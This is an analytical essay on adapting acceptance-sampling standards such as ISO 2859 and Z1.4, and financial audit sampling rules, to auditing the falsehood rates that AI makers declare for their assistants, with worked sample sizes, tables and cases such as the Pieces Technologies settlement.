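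For those users, the pressure would have to come from a regulator, or from a certification body of the kind Evans and colleagues proposed, whose certificate the maker would fear losing. The recent history of acceptance sampling supports this. Göb and colleagues report that routine sampling of finished goods has been disappearing from industry for decades but continues particularly in pharmaceuticals, medical devices and food, where regulators require it. Publicity may also exert some pressure, though a maker would probably take a bad headline less seriously than a cancelled order. Without an authority that can impose a consequence, moving an assistant to "tightened inspection" would only mean that the auditor fails it more often.

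### The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1

ISO dates the third edition of ISO 2859-1 to January 2026. It replaces the 1999 edition, and its main addition is skip-lot inspection. When a supplier has a consistently good record, the inspector can now examine only some lots and accept the others without inspection. Both the producer and the product must qualify for this, and they can lose the qualification. The edition includes procedures for choosing the inspected lots at random and a comparison of the risks with those of inspecting every lot.

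Skip-lot inspection of the assistant might mean auditing four randomly chosen months a year. The choice must be random because a maker that knew which months were exempt could use its more careful and more expensive settings only in the audited months. Qualification would need to depend on the model as well as the company. ISO intends the standard for lots from one producer using one production process, and the older rules already return a supplier to normal inspection when production becomes irregular. It would be reasonable to return to normal inspection when a new model is released, until that model qualifies for lighter inspection.

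The new edition also replaces the printed OC curves with methods for computing them. BSI's *What is BS ISO 2859-1* says this makes the standard easier to combine with digital tools. A computer can do the calculation almost instantly, and a curve for the exact plan is better than one read off a small chart. But users who skip the calculation will now see an AQL and an acceptance number without a curve showing the risk. A truthfulness audit should print its curve, or at least the error rates that pass 95% and 10% of the time.

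Z1.4 will probably follow ISO's revision. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reported plans to revise the American standard to reflect ISO's updates and corrections. In April, he also warned that ISO's editors had introduced errors into the approved draft that needed correction before publication. Until the revised Z1.4 appears, the 2003 text, which ASQ reaffirmed in 2018, remains current and doesn't include the new kind of skip-lot stage.

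### Choosing a limit for false answers

The tables list AQLs starting from 0.01%, each about 1.6 times the one before. This spacing makes the tables convenient to print. The tables don't indicate which AQL suits a bolt, a tin of peas or an AI-generated answer about a visa. Traditionally, each industry has chosen its own.

A US agricultural regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, is unusually explicit about how to choose an AQL. Users should consider how serious the defect is, what processes can achieve under good commercial practice, what consumers prefer and what inspection costs. According to the regulation, if normal production cannot keep defects below 2%, an AQL of 0.15% may be impractical even if desirable. This approach makes sense for canned vegetables because decades of production have shown what a competent firm can do and buyers know roughly what they are getting.

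AI-generated text has no such settled practice. Falsehood rates vary widely with the question, and last year's best rate may be poor today. An AQL based on what most makers now achieve would allow the faults they share. If every assistant gave false answers to 5% of questions about medicines, an AQL based on good commercial practice would be about 5% and would make patients no safer. The auditor has to base the limit on the harm false statements could do, and may well need several limits, since Z1.4 already permits a stricter AQL for more serious classes of error.

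The rest of the scheme needs less change to work for AI-generated text. An auditor can state both risks before drawing the sample, check more answers after failures and fewer after a long run of good results, and stop certifying a maker that keeps failing. These rules require a series of audits and a maker that would be harmed by failing them.

Z1.4 also specifies that naming an AQL gives the supplier no right to knowingly deliver a nonconforming item. An AI maker should have to accept the same rule along with any limit. If the maker learns that its assistant states the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller, it would have to correct the fault, even if the month's falsehood rate is 0.4% and the AQL is 1%.

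## Testing a falsehood rate that the maker has declared

The maker claims that 1% of the assistant's answers contain a false statement. AQL plans were never meant to test such claims. ISO 2859-4 (2020) is the part of ISO's standard written for audits. In its introduction, ISO warns inspectors not to use the lot-by-lot procedures of Parts 1 to 3 to verify a declared quality level in reviews, audits or systematic tests.

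ISO explains that those procedures serve another purpose, which is to give a buyer and a seller a simple rule for releasing goods after checking a few of them. The two parties don't need a sharp border between acceptable and unacceptable quality, and the rule doesn't refer to any declared level. ISO chose the quality levels in the tables and balanced the risks for that kind of trade. An audit, by contrast, can find that a company's public statement is wrong. Both the auditor and the company need to know beforehand how likely the audit is to reach that finding by mistake, and how likely it is to miss a statement that is wrong.

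Z1.4 is the American counterpart of ISO 2859-1, so the same reasoning applies to any proposal to model truthfulness audits on it. The arithmetic of Z1.4 is mostly fine. Suppose the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of contradicting a maker whose true rate is 1%. With 200 answers, the auditor would have to allow 5 false ones, as Z1.4 does. With 1,250, the auditor would have to allow 19, and Z1.4 allows 21. The problem is that people take a pass to confirm the declared 1%, which it cannot do, because an assistant with a rate of 1.5% passes Z1.4's 1,250-answer plan about three times in four.

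### How ISO 2859-4 works

Under Part 4, the supplier states a declared quality level (DQL), here 1%. The auditor chooses one of four levels of discrimination, numbered 0 to III, and looks up the sample size n and the acceptance limit c. If more than c of the n randomly chosen items are nonconforming, the sample contradicts the declaration. The auditor may divide the sample among days or other sources of variation, in proportion to their size.

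The levels differ mainly in their limiting quality ratio (LQR), which is how many times higher than the declared rate the true rate must be for the auditor to have at most a 10% chance of failing to contradict the declaration. ISO's ratios range from roughly 4 to 13. At levels I to III, the risk of contradicting a true declaration is below 5%, with a few exceptions for high declared rates. At level 0, which ISO added in 2020, that risk is close to 20%.

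For a declared rate of 1%, the plans in ISO's table have these properties under the binomial formula:

| Level | Plan | Contradicts a true rate of 1% | Fails to contradict a true rate of 3% | True rate it fails to contradict 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (20, 0) | 18.2% | 54.4% | 10.9% |
| I | (34, 1) | 4.5% | 72.8% | 11.0% |
| II | (82, 2) | 4.9% | 55.2% | 6.4% |
| III | (127, 3) | 3.9% | 46.9% | 5.2% |

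ISO made level II the standard choice in the 2002 edition, where the plan for a declared 1% was (80, 2). Under the current plan, the auditor checks 82 answers, which takes about 41 hours at half an hour each, and contradicts the maker if three or more are false. This rarely happens to a maker who has told the truth. But if the true rate is 3%, so that the assistant gives 60,000 false answers a month instead of 20,000, the auditor misses the difference more than half the time. Even at level III, the auditor misses it 47% of the time.

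ISO openly accepts this weakness because making both risks small would require "a rather large sample". Part 4 therefore gives priority to limiting the risk of contradicting a correct declaration, and uses a moderate sample. By the binomial formula, an auditor needs 390 answers, with up to 7 false ones allowed, to keep the risk of contradicting a correct declaration of 1% at 5% and the risk of missing a true rate of 3% at 10%. Detecting a true rate of 2% equally reliably takes about 1,235 answers.

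### What the auditor may say after a pass

Because the two risks are so unequal, ISO prescribes wording of different strength for the two results. A sample that contradicts the declaration at levels I to III is strong evidence against it, but if the sample does not contradict it, the prescribed wording is only: "we have not, in this limited sample, found strong evidence of nonconformance". An honest certificate for the assistant might read: "We checked 82 answers and did not find strong evidence that more than 1% are false. An assistant with a rate of 3% would pass this test 55% of the time." Few makers would want to publish that wording, which is a good reason to require it.

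The standard is not entirely consistent here, because its decision rule also classifies a population as conforming when the sample doesn't contradict the declaration. A public audit should report only that the sample didn't contradict the declaration, since most readers will never see the OC curve.

A contradiction also needs some care if the auditor returns every month. A maker whose rate is exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of being wrongly contradicted by any one sample, but a 46% chance of this happening at least once in twelve months. Pooling the samples would be better. Five months at level II yield 410 answers, roughly the number needed to distinguish 1% from 3%, as long as the assistant has not changed over that period.

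### Where the maker got its 1%

Part 4 requires a sound basis for the declared level and forbids suppliers from deliberately overstating or understating it. It also includes a caution that is important for AI systems, that auditors must not use these plans if the supplier estimated the declared level from a sample of the same population, because the plans treat that level as exact.

An AI maker's figure will usually be an estimate of this kind. Suppose the maker checked 500 of its answers and found 5 false ones. Its estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The auditor then checks 82 answers and finds 3 false ones, which contradicts the declaration under the plan (82, 2). But if both samples came from the same population of answers, at least 3 of the 8 false answers found in total would fall in the auditor's sample by chance about 9% of the time, so the maker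 may have just had a lucky sample.

The auditor can handle this by comparing the two samples directly, which usually takes more checks than Part 4 prescribes. Alternatively, the maker can declare a ceiling on its falsehood rate, in this example 2.3%, and publish the sample behind it. That would be closer to ISO's idea of a declared level, which a supplier gives when it has good reason to believe that quality is no worse. It would also reward makers for checking more of their own answers, because a larger sample would usually justify a lower ceiling.

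### Limiting-quality plans and the burden of proof

Under Part 4, the maker's claim stands unless the evidence against it is strong. That seems right for a regulator about to accuse a company of deception, but it is much less suitable for a hospital deciding whether to rely on an assistant, because the hospital wants evidence that the assistant is good enough.

ISO 2859-2, by contrast, starts from a limiting quality, the bad level that the buyer wants to keep out. Its plans protect the buyer well even when a lot comes on its own, but ISO acknowledges that they may carry a high risk of rejecting lots that both sides would consider acceptable. A zero-failure plan for the assistant can have the same drawback. To limit the chance of passing an assistant with a 3% falsehood rate to 10%, the auditor has to check 76 answers and fail the assistant if any is false. An assistant whose true rate is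 1% would fail this test 53% of the time.

With about 80 checks, an auditor can protect either a truthful maker or the users, but not both. With 390 checks, the auditor can protect both, so it matters much less who should bear the burden of proof.

### A law that fixes two points on the curve

The EU's Measuring Instruments Directive, which covers products such as gas and electricity meters, taximeters and weighing machines, already sets limits for both sides. It lets an independent body verify a batch from a random sample if the sampling system meets two conditions. The nonconformity rate at which a batch has a 95% chance of acceptance must be below 1%, and the rate at which it has a 5% chance must be below 7%.

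The authorities and the statisticians disagree about what this means. According to Müller (2019), in *Optimal acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, the authorities require the OC curve to pass below both points. This protects the buyer at the 7% point, but at the 1% point it means that a plan is valid only if it rejects more than 5% of batches in which exactly 1% of the instruments are faulty, with no upper limit on the share rejected. One plan that official guidance takes from ISO 2859-1, (50, 0), rejects 39.5% of such batches.

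Müller also found that the borrowed ISO plans require larger samples than the Directive does. For batches of 150,001 to 500,000 instruments, the guidance recommends checking 800 and allowing 10 failures. Müller's optimal plan for any large batch checks 88 and allows 2 failures. It rejects 5.9% of batches in which 1% of instruments would fail, and accepts 4.9% of batches in which 7% would fail. The Directive does not require the sample to keep growing with the batch.

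Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021), in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, proposed reading the Directive's two conditions as upper limits on both risks. A batch with at most 1% faulty instruments should fail no more than 5% of the time, and one with 7% or more should pass no more than 5% of the time. For a very large batch, the smallest plan that meets both limits tests 109 instruments and passes the batch if at most 3 are faulty. Its actual risks are 2.4% and 4.9%. They recommend rewriting the Directive to state these limits unambiguously.

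A law on AI falsehood rates could copy the two-point design, and should state which side of each point the curve must lie on. It would also have to specify how far apart the points are. The Directive does not specify how often products with rates between 1% and 7% should pass, and an assistant with a rate of 3% would pass the (109, 3) plan 59% of the time. Lowering the upper point to 3% while keeping both risks at 5% would increase the sample to about 520 answers. Klauenberg and colleagues point out that the harm from a wrong decision varies greatly between instruments, although the Directive sets one pair of risks for all of them. The same objection would apply to setting one pair for both answers about recipes and answers about drug doses.

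### Pieces Technologies and 1 in 100,000

At least one AI company has had to answer to a public authority for an error rate it declared. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had generated more than 1 million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, a rate it guaranteed by contract. It later advertised a rate of less than 1 in 100,000, a hundred times lower.

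The state's investigation concluded that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. The company agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly and ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. It denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

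Neither the company's 2023 announcement nor the Attorney General's press release gives a sample size. Under the zero-failure formula, the company would have had to check 299,572 summaries and find no severe errors to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 or worse at a 5% risk. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, enough for that sample, but checking it at half an hour per summary would take about 75 people a year. In 2023 the company's chief executive said it was on track for less than one severe error in a million summaries. Supporting that figure would take almost 3 million summaries without a severe error, about three times as many as the company had announced by then.

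If such a claim is wildly wrong, a regulator could disprove it with less than a fiftieth of the work that the company needed to support it. If the true rate is the advertised 1 in 100,000, a random sample of 5,129 summaries has only a 5% chance of containing a severe error. One severe error in a sample of that size would therefore contradict the advertisement by Part 4's usual standard, although ISO's tables stop at a declared rate of 1 in 10,000 and contain no plan for this case. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the advertised rate, the sample would almost certainly contain a severe error. If it were 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised rate, the sample would contain one only 40% of the time, so the regulator might well miss the false claim.

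Testing a declared rate assumes that both sides agree on what a severe hallucination is. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company replied that the dispute concerned only how it reported rates under its own severity classification, and that no industry-wide classification existed. This is a fair point about the industry, but the lack of a shared standard also weakens the advertised rate. A company that grades its own errors can lower its "severe" rate by moving errors into a milder class, and an auditor can test the claim only after seeing the grading rules.

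### The rates that AI makers published in 2026

OpenAI published a hallucination rate for its model GPT-6 Astra at launch on September 3, 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the announcement first gave 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the following evening. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. Noise of that size is about as large as the 4.2% rate itself.

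Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation contains barely any details of the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. That number determines how precisely the test can estimate the error rate. If OpenAI found 21 errors in 500 items, the true rate on that kind of question could plausibly be anywhere from under 3% to over 6%. Estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 1,550 items.

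A declared rate also depends on where the questions came from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company built its main safety tests around difficult cases and that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Readers need an equally clear statement about the hallucination test before they can tell whether 4.2% describes ordinary use. The launch announcement says that each score is the highest at any effort setting, so the scores may describe a slower and more expensive configuration than most people get.

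Even if OpenAI properly declared the 4.2% rate, Part 4 would provide only a weak test of it. The next value up in the table is 6.5%, for which level II requires a sample of 15 answers and allows up to 2 to be false. If the assistant's true rate were 32%, the sample would still fail to contradict the declaration one time in ten. ISO cautions that very small samples discriminate poorly, and an auditor should design a larger plan for any declared rate this high.

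Other published figures are even harder to test. For an earlier model, GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that 0.8% of claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error, according to the technology site Aigazine. Another AI model with web access did the grading. A company could quote either figure as its error rate, and an audit that counted responses would quickly find a rate above the lower one. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI claimed 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance, according to the *Public evidence library*. That could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%, so an auditor given only the reduction has no rate to test.

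An error rate also depends on how often the model declines to answer. If an assistant answers 12 of 100 questions wrongly and says it is unsure on another 55, its error rate is 12% per question but about 27% per attempted answer. The AI company Anthropic treats not guessing when the model is unsure as part of honesty, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview. A later model, Mythos 5.1, declines less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and Anthropic reports that it gives more correct and more incorrect answers as a result. A maker could therefore lower its declared falsehood rate by having the assistant say "I'm not sure" more often. Users might welcome that up to a point, but a declaration should state both the share of questions the assistant declined and the share it got wrong.

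## The tolerable deviation rate in financial audits

A company's accounts, like an AI maker's declared rate of 1%, are a statement by the party under examination. *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), explains that auditors generally sample to corroborate figures the client has already compiled, not to estimate something unknown. They often sample only 25 or 60 items, whereas a truthfulness auditor needs about 390 answers to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. Financial auditors can use so few partly because many of their samples test a control rather than the accounts, and partly because they have other evidence.

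### Choosing the tolerable rate and the sample size

The auditor first defines the control and what counts as a deviation from it. In one of the AICPA's examples, a company requires a "Paid" stamp on every paid invoice, so a deviation is a paid invoice without the stamp. "Lack of effective cancellation" would be a poor definition because effective cancellation isn't part of the company's rule. A company may also require more than the auditor needs. If it requires four approvals for a purchase order but the auditor considers one sufficient, the auditor can ignore the absence of the other three.

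The auditor then sets the tolerable rate of deviation, the highest rate of control failures the auditor would accept without relying less on the control. The PCAOB suggests 5% or less for an auditor who plans to rely heavily on the control and has no other test of it. A rate of 10% or more may be reasonable for an auditor who plans to rely on it less, or who has also watched the staff apply it. The AICPA gives these illustrative ranges:

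| Planned reliance on the control | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|
| Substantial | 2–7% |
| Moderate | 6–12% |
| Little | 11–20% |
| None | no test |

A tolerable rate of 20% therefore means that the control will reduce the auditor's other work very little, not that the auditor is content for one payment in five to lack approval. The auditor sets this rate when planning the audit, whereas an AQL is agreed between buyer and supplier.

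The main risk is that the auditor relies on a control that fails more often than the tolerable rate. This is the consumer's risk, and the PCAOB mentions 5% to 10% as a possible level. Distrusting a good control matters less to auditors, who respond by testing more of the accounts and ordinarily still reach the right opinion, at greater cost. Samples that allow no deviations are therefore much easier to accept in finance than in a public audit of an AI system. A control with a true deviation rate of 1% fails the plan (60, 0) about 45% of the time, but the company only faces a longer audit, whereas an AI maker could lose a certificate.

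Finally, the auditor estimates how often the control fails, usually from last year's results and a general impression of the company. The closer this expected rate is to the tolerable rate, the larger the sample. For a tolerable rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, the AICPA's sample size grows from 59 items at an expected rate of zero to 93 at 1%, 181 at 2% and 361 at 3%. The AICPA includes the largest sizes only as illustrations, without suggesting they are worth the cost. An auditor who expects a rate at or above the tolerable one generally skips the test and examines the accounts directly.

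### Sixty items with no deviations

To see why the PCAOB's auditor can be satisfied with a tolerable rate of 5% after finding no deviations in 60 items, suppose that an auditor finds d deviations and wants the upper limit, U, at a risk of 5%. This is the true rate at which a sample of 60 would contain d or fewer deviations only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} C(60,i)\,U^i(1-U)^{60-i} = 0.05$$

With no deviations, only the first term remains. The equation becomes (1 − U)^60 = 0.05, so U is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or 4.9%, just under the tolerable rate. With one deviation there are two terms, (1 − U)^60 + 60U(1 − U)^59 = 0.05, and trial and error gives 7.7%. The same method gives the other limits:

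| Deviations in 60 items | Rate in the sample | Upper limit at 5% risk | Upper limit at 10% risk | Chance of so few if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | 6.3% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 42% |

The AICPA's printed tables have the same limits, rounded up to the next tenth of a percentage point.

The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds two or more deviations may consider the risk unacceptably high, and leaves one deviation to the auditor's judgement. Even one appears to be too many for a tolerable rate of 5%, since the upper limit in the table is 6.3% even at a risk of 10%. An auditor who looked only at the sample rate of 1.7% would probably miss this.

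An upper limit of 7.7% on the deviation rate is too high for a tolerable rate of 5% but is within the AICPA's range for moderate reliance, so the auditor can rely on the control a little less and test more of the accounts. A truthfulness audit that ends in a published result would need graded certificates, rather than a simple pass or fail, to allow a similar middle option.

### Missing records, fraud and haphazard samples

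If the auditor can't examine an item, such as a missing document, it ordinarily counts as a deviation. This rule guards against a company hiding deviations by losing the records. In a sample of 60 with no other deviations, one missing document raises the upper limit on the deviation rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. However, the AICPA lets the auditor replace a properly voided or inapplicable document with another.

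The same distinction would work for an AI maker's controls. Suppose the maker has promised to log a source check for every answer about medicines. Such an answer without a logged check is a deviation. If the auditor draws an answer about football, the control doesn't apply, so the auditor draws another answer to replace it.

Applying the rule to false answers would be harsher, since some statements are difficult for anyone to verify. The PCAOB's milder rule for direct tests of the accounts would suit these cases better. Under that rule, the auditor needs to find another way to check unexamined items only if treating them as wrong would change the conclusion.

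Auditors also have to consider the cause of each deviation. A clerk who misunderstood an instruction may have repeated the mistake hundreds of times, while a careless omission may have happened only once. Deliberate wrongdoing ordinarily requires a broader inquiry than an error does. A log recording a source check that never took place would count as one deviation, just as a missing log would, but it would also give the auditor a reason to doubt the other 59 logs.

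The PCAOB allows an auditor to select items haphazardly, meaning without a fixed method but also without conscious bias, and to judge the result without calculating sampling risk. The sample should ordinarily be at least as large as an efficient statistical one. This flexibility made sense when the records were paper vouchers, but an auditor of stored answers would rarely have a good reason to use it.

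### What large audit firms do

Auditing standards leave the numbers to professional judgement, so the firms' internal policies matter. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the national offices of the four largest accounting firms and two other international ones. Five of the six gave figures for tests of controls. Four of these plan for no deviations, and firm 6 for at most one. The last column shows the sample that each firm's settings imply if it expects none:

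| Firm | Tolerable rate | Confidence level | Implied sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60–90% | 9–22 |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 3 | 6–9.5% | 90% | 24–38 |
| 4 | 5–10% | 90–95% | 22–59 |
| 6 | 6–10% | 90–95% | 22–49 |

A confidence level of 90% corresponds to a risk of 10%. Excluding the first firm's lower confidence levels, the samples range from 22 to 59 items, so the PCAOB's example of 60 items is at the demanding end of ordinary practice. A firm that finds no deviations in 22 items can conclude only that the deviation rate is probably below 10%.

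The firms disagreed about what to do after finding a deviation. Two said the auditor can double the sample and still rely on the control if the additional items are clean. Another said it typically doesn't expand its samples, because further deviations are likely to turn up. Doubling also makes a bad control more likely to pass. With a first sample of 22, a control that fails 10% of the time has a 9.8% chance of passing if the auditor never expands the sample, and a 12.2% chance if the auditor tests another 22 items after finding a single deviation.

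The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the United Kingdom, found a similar pattern at seven firms in its *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* (2023). For a control that operates several times a day, the firms test 10 to 60 items when they plan for no deviations. They use the smallest samples only when they need little assurance and consider the control low-risk. If none of the ten items shows a deviation, the upper limit on the deviation rate at a risk of 10% is still 20.6%. Two firms let their auditors plan for one deviation, which increases the sample from 25 to 40.

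Auditors do not always select samples at random. Five of the six firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed allowed haphazard selection in tests of controls, and only one of those five required a larger sample to compensate. In several of the audits the FRC examined, the paperwork recorded a random sample although the team had chosen the items haphazardly. All seven British firms agreed to consider making random selection their stated preference.

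### Two-stage plans in ISO 28596

Audit firms mostly leave it to judgement how far a good record should reduce a sample. The two-stage plans of ISO 28596 come with tables for it. The auditor chooses a tolerance, a nominal confidence level between 70% and 99%, and a level of "trust". ISO prescribes low trust when the auditor has no experience of the population or bad experience, and high trust only when there is strong evidence of good performance. For a tolerance of 5% and a confidence level of 70%, the plans are:

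| Trust | First sample | Fails at once with | Second sample | Passes if both samples contain at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 4 or more | 260 | 14 |
| Medium | 30 | 4 or more | 120 | 7 |
| High | 24 | 5 or more | 103 | 5 |

A first sample with no deviations passes immediately. In one of ISO's examples, an auditor tests whether a retailer's staff sign delivery notes for incoming goods. The tolerance is 5%, the confidence level is 80% and trust is high, so the first sample is 32 delivery notes. All 32 are signed, so the auditor classifies the control as effective.

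ISO's tolerance of 5% gives less protection than a tolerable rate of 5% in the PCAOB's example. By the binomial formula, if a control's true deviation rate is exactly 5%, the low-trust and high-trust plans above each pass it about half the time, while the plan (60, 0) passes it 4.6% of the time. If the true rate is 10%, the low-trust plan passes it about 2% of the time and the high-trust plan about 9%.

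In another of ISO's examples, an auditor with a tolerance of 5% finds 4 wrong valuations among 52 stocks of raw materials, then 7 among another 185. The total of 11 is the most the plan allows, so the accounts pass. The error rate in the combined sample is 4.6%, but the upper limit on the true rate at a risk of 5%, calculated as if the sample size had been fixed at 237, is about 7.6%. An auditor following the PCAOB's example would not have concluded that the rate was below 5%.

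A rate of 5% can therefore refer to three different parts of an OC curve. In Z1.4, an AQL of 5% lies near the top, where most lots pass. In these ISO 28596 plans, a tolerance of 5% lies near the middle. In a typical test of controls, a tolerable rate of 5% lies near the bottom, where few bad controls pass. If a law or contract specified only that "the tolerable falsehood rate is 5%", the maker and the users could read it in opposite ways.

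ISO's trust levels might suit repeated audits of the same assistant. A maker with a year of good results could be audited with a first sample of 24 instead of 36, and would go back to low trust when it releases a new model.

### Why a skipped check is not a false answer

A deviation, such as a missing signature, produces a misstatement in the accounts only if both occur on the same transaction. The PCAOB therefore expects a given rate of deviations to result in a lower rate of misstatements, and auditors can tolerate more missing signatures than wrong amounts. They set the limit for misstatements as an amount of money, called the tolerable misstatement, rather than as a share of items.

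Suppose the assistant's maker requires a program to compare every answer with its cited source before the user sees it. An answer that doesn't get this check is a deviation, and an answer containing a false statement is an error. The auditor inspects the logs of 60 random answers and finds that the program checked all of them. This supports the conclusion that the assistant skips the check less than 5% of the time, but it doesn't measure how many answers contain false statements.

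If s is the share of answers that skip the check, the overall falsehood rate F is

$$F = s\,f_{\text{skipped}} + (1-s)\,f_{\text{checked}}$$

where the two f terms are the falsehood rates among skipped and checked answers. With s at 5%, three assistants with the same rate of skipped checks could look like this:

| False among skipped answers | False among checked answers | Overall falsehood rate | False answers a month |
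|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 1.0% | 20,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 1.0% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 8% | 8.1% | 162,000 |

The first maker could eliminate its false answers by always running the check. The second would gain nothing from doing so, because its check has no effect. The third has a falsehood rate well above its deviation rate, whereas the PCAOB ordinarily expects misstatements in accounts to be less frequent than deviations.

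That expectation holds when transactions that pass through the control are mostly right. This is a reasonable assumption about a payment that a competent clerk prepared and a manager approved, but it is less safe for a generated answer. The cited source may be wrong or out of date, or the checking program may confirm that the page mentions the drug without noticing that the dose is different. The program may also skip checks mostly on difficult questions, for example if it gives up after a few seconds. The auditor should therefore count the missing checks and ask why each one is missing.

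A single sample can measure both rates. The PCAOB allows such dual-purpose samples if the auditor uses the larger of the two sizes and evaluates deviations and errors separately. An auditor who is already fact-checking 299 answers would need little extra time to read the log for each. Unlike two separate samples, a combined sample also shows whether each false answer passed the source check. If the auditor finds six false answers and all six passed, the check offers little protection, even if the program never skips it.

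Christensen and colleagues found that firms sample less often when testing automated controls than when testing manual ones. That makes sense for software that applies the same tax rate to every invoice, since a few cases show whether it works. But if the source checker is a language model, it may accept a claim on one run and reject it on the next, so an auditor would be wise to sample its decisions as if they came from a manual control.

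### The audit risk model

An auditor who tests a control wants to know how much checking of the accounts it can replace. The PCAOB illustrates the trade-off with a formula:

$$AR = IR \times CR \times AP \times TD$$

AR, the audit risk, is the chance that an intolerably large misstatement remains undetected after the audit. IR, the inherent risk, is how susceptible the accounts are to such a misstatement before any controls. CR, the control risk, is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent it or catch it in time. AP is the chance that the auditor's analytical procedures and other tests also miss it. Analytical procedures include comparing this year's figures with last year's, or the stock in the warehouse with recent purchases and sales. TD is the risk that remains for the detailed test, in which the auditor checks individual items.

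The auditor decides on an acceptable audit risk, judges the next three quantities and solves for TD:

$$TD = \frac{AR}{IR \times CR \times AP}$$

The PCAOB's table is based on an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%, the maximum. The first two columns below come from the row with a control risk of 50%, meaning that the controls would let an intolerable misstatement through half the time. The last column uses the zero-failure formula to give the number of the assistant's answers needed to rule out a falsehood rate of 1%.

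| Chance that other tests miss the problem (AP) | Risk allowed in the detailed test (TD) | Answers to check, with none false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | no detailed test may be needed | possibly none |
| 30% | 33% | 110 |
| 50% | 20% | 161 |
| 100% | 10% | 230 |

With AP at 30%, for example, TD is 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or one third. A sample that would miss a bad assistant one time in three is acceptable here because the auditor relies on it only if the controls and the other tests have already failed to reveal a problem. If neither would reveal one, CR and AP are both 100%, TD is 5%, and the auditor again needs 299 answers.

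At half an hour per answer, the reduction from 299 to 110 saves about 95 hours. Audit firms make such reductions. According to Christensen and colleagues, one firm considers a 30% confidence level appropriate for a detailed test when inherent and control risks are low and analytical procedures are effective, but requires 95% when the risks are high and the procedures are ineffective.

The smaller sample depends on judgements that are difficult to check. The PCAOB does not intend the model as a complete formula, and multiplying the risks treats them as independent. Suppose that the maker's source checker misses an intolerable rate of false answers half the time, the auditor's other test misses it 30% of the time, and the checker fails whenever the other test does. The chance that both fail is then 30%, not 15%. An auditor who allows a risk of one third in the sample then has an overall risk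 of 10% instead of 5%. Getting back to 5% would require checking 179 answers instead of 110. The two tests could easily fail together like this if both use language models that learned from similar text.

Some firms' methods seem to require less testing than the PCAOB's formula. In an example from the FRC's review, an auditor needs 90% confidence, subtracts the 60% obtained from controls, and seeks only the remaining 30% from the detailed test. If the 60% and 30% were independent chances of detecting a problem, the chance of missing it would be 40% × 70%, or 28%, not 10%. Under the PCAOB's formula, the detailed test would need 75% confidence. In a zero-failure test for an error rate of 5%, that requires 28 items, while 30% confidence requires 7.

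The FRC also found that audit teams often gave little or no explanation of why they could rely on other work. Several teams had overestimated how much evidence that work provided, and most of these tested too few items to support a conclusion. The FRC notes that confidence levels come from statistics about populations and don't transfer easily to procedures with no statistical basis. A truthfulness auditor would have almost none of the decades of experience that financial auditors have in making these judgements.

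### Other evidence about an AI system

The PCAOB warns financial auditors that risk levels from other fields may not suit their work, because an audit includes many interrelated tests and sources of evidence. For the same reason, a truthfulness auditor cannot adopt a financial auditor's sample of 25 without something to replace the controls, reconciliations and comparisons that supplement it.

The maker's own controls are an obvious candidate. An auditor with the access that Brundage and colleagues propose could test whether source checks run, whether staff correct errors that users report, and whether each new model passes a factual test before release. Some of these controls operate only a few times a year. For a monthly control, the AICPA and the British firms suggest testing two to four occasions. This gives weak evidence. If the maker skipped one monthly review in a year, an auditor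 who inspects 4 of the 12 has only a one-in-three chance of finding the omission.

An auditor has to know how effective a control is, as well as whether it operates. The auditor could test this by putting known false answers through the source checker and counting how many it stops. However, a checker that stops half of all false answers might reduce the falsehood rate from 3% to 1.5%, which would still exceed a limit of 1% every month. The control risk in the audit risk model would then be 100%, not 50%.

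For analytical procedures, the auditor could track measures that should change with the falsehood rate, such as user complaints, the share of answers that users ask the assistant to correct, or how often it gives conflicting answers to the same question. A sudden rise in complaints while the maker still declares a 1% falsehood rate would need an explanation, as would rising sales at a company that was shipping fewer goods. However, complaints reveal only the falsehoods that users notice, and users may miss a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar subject.

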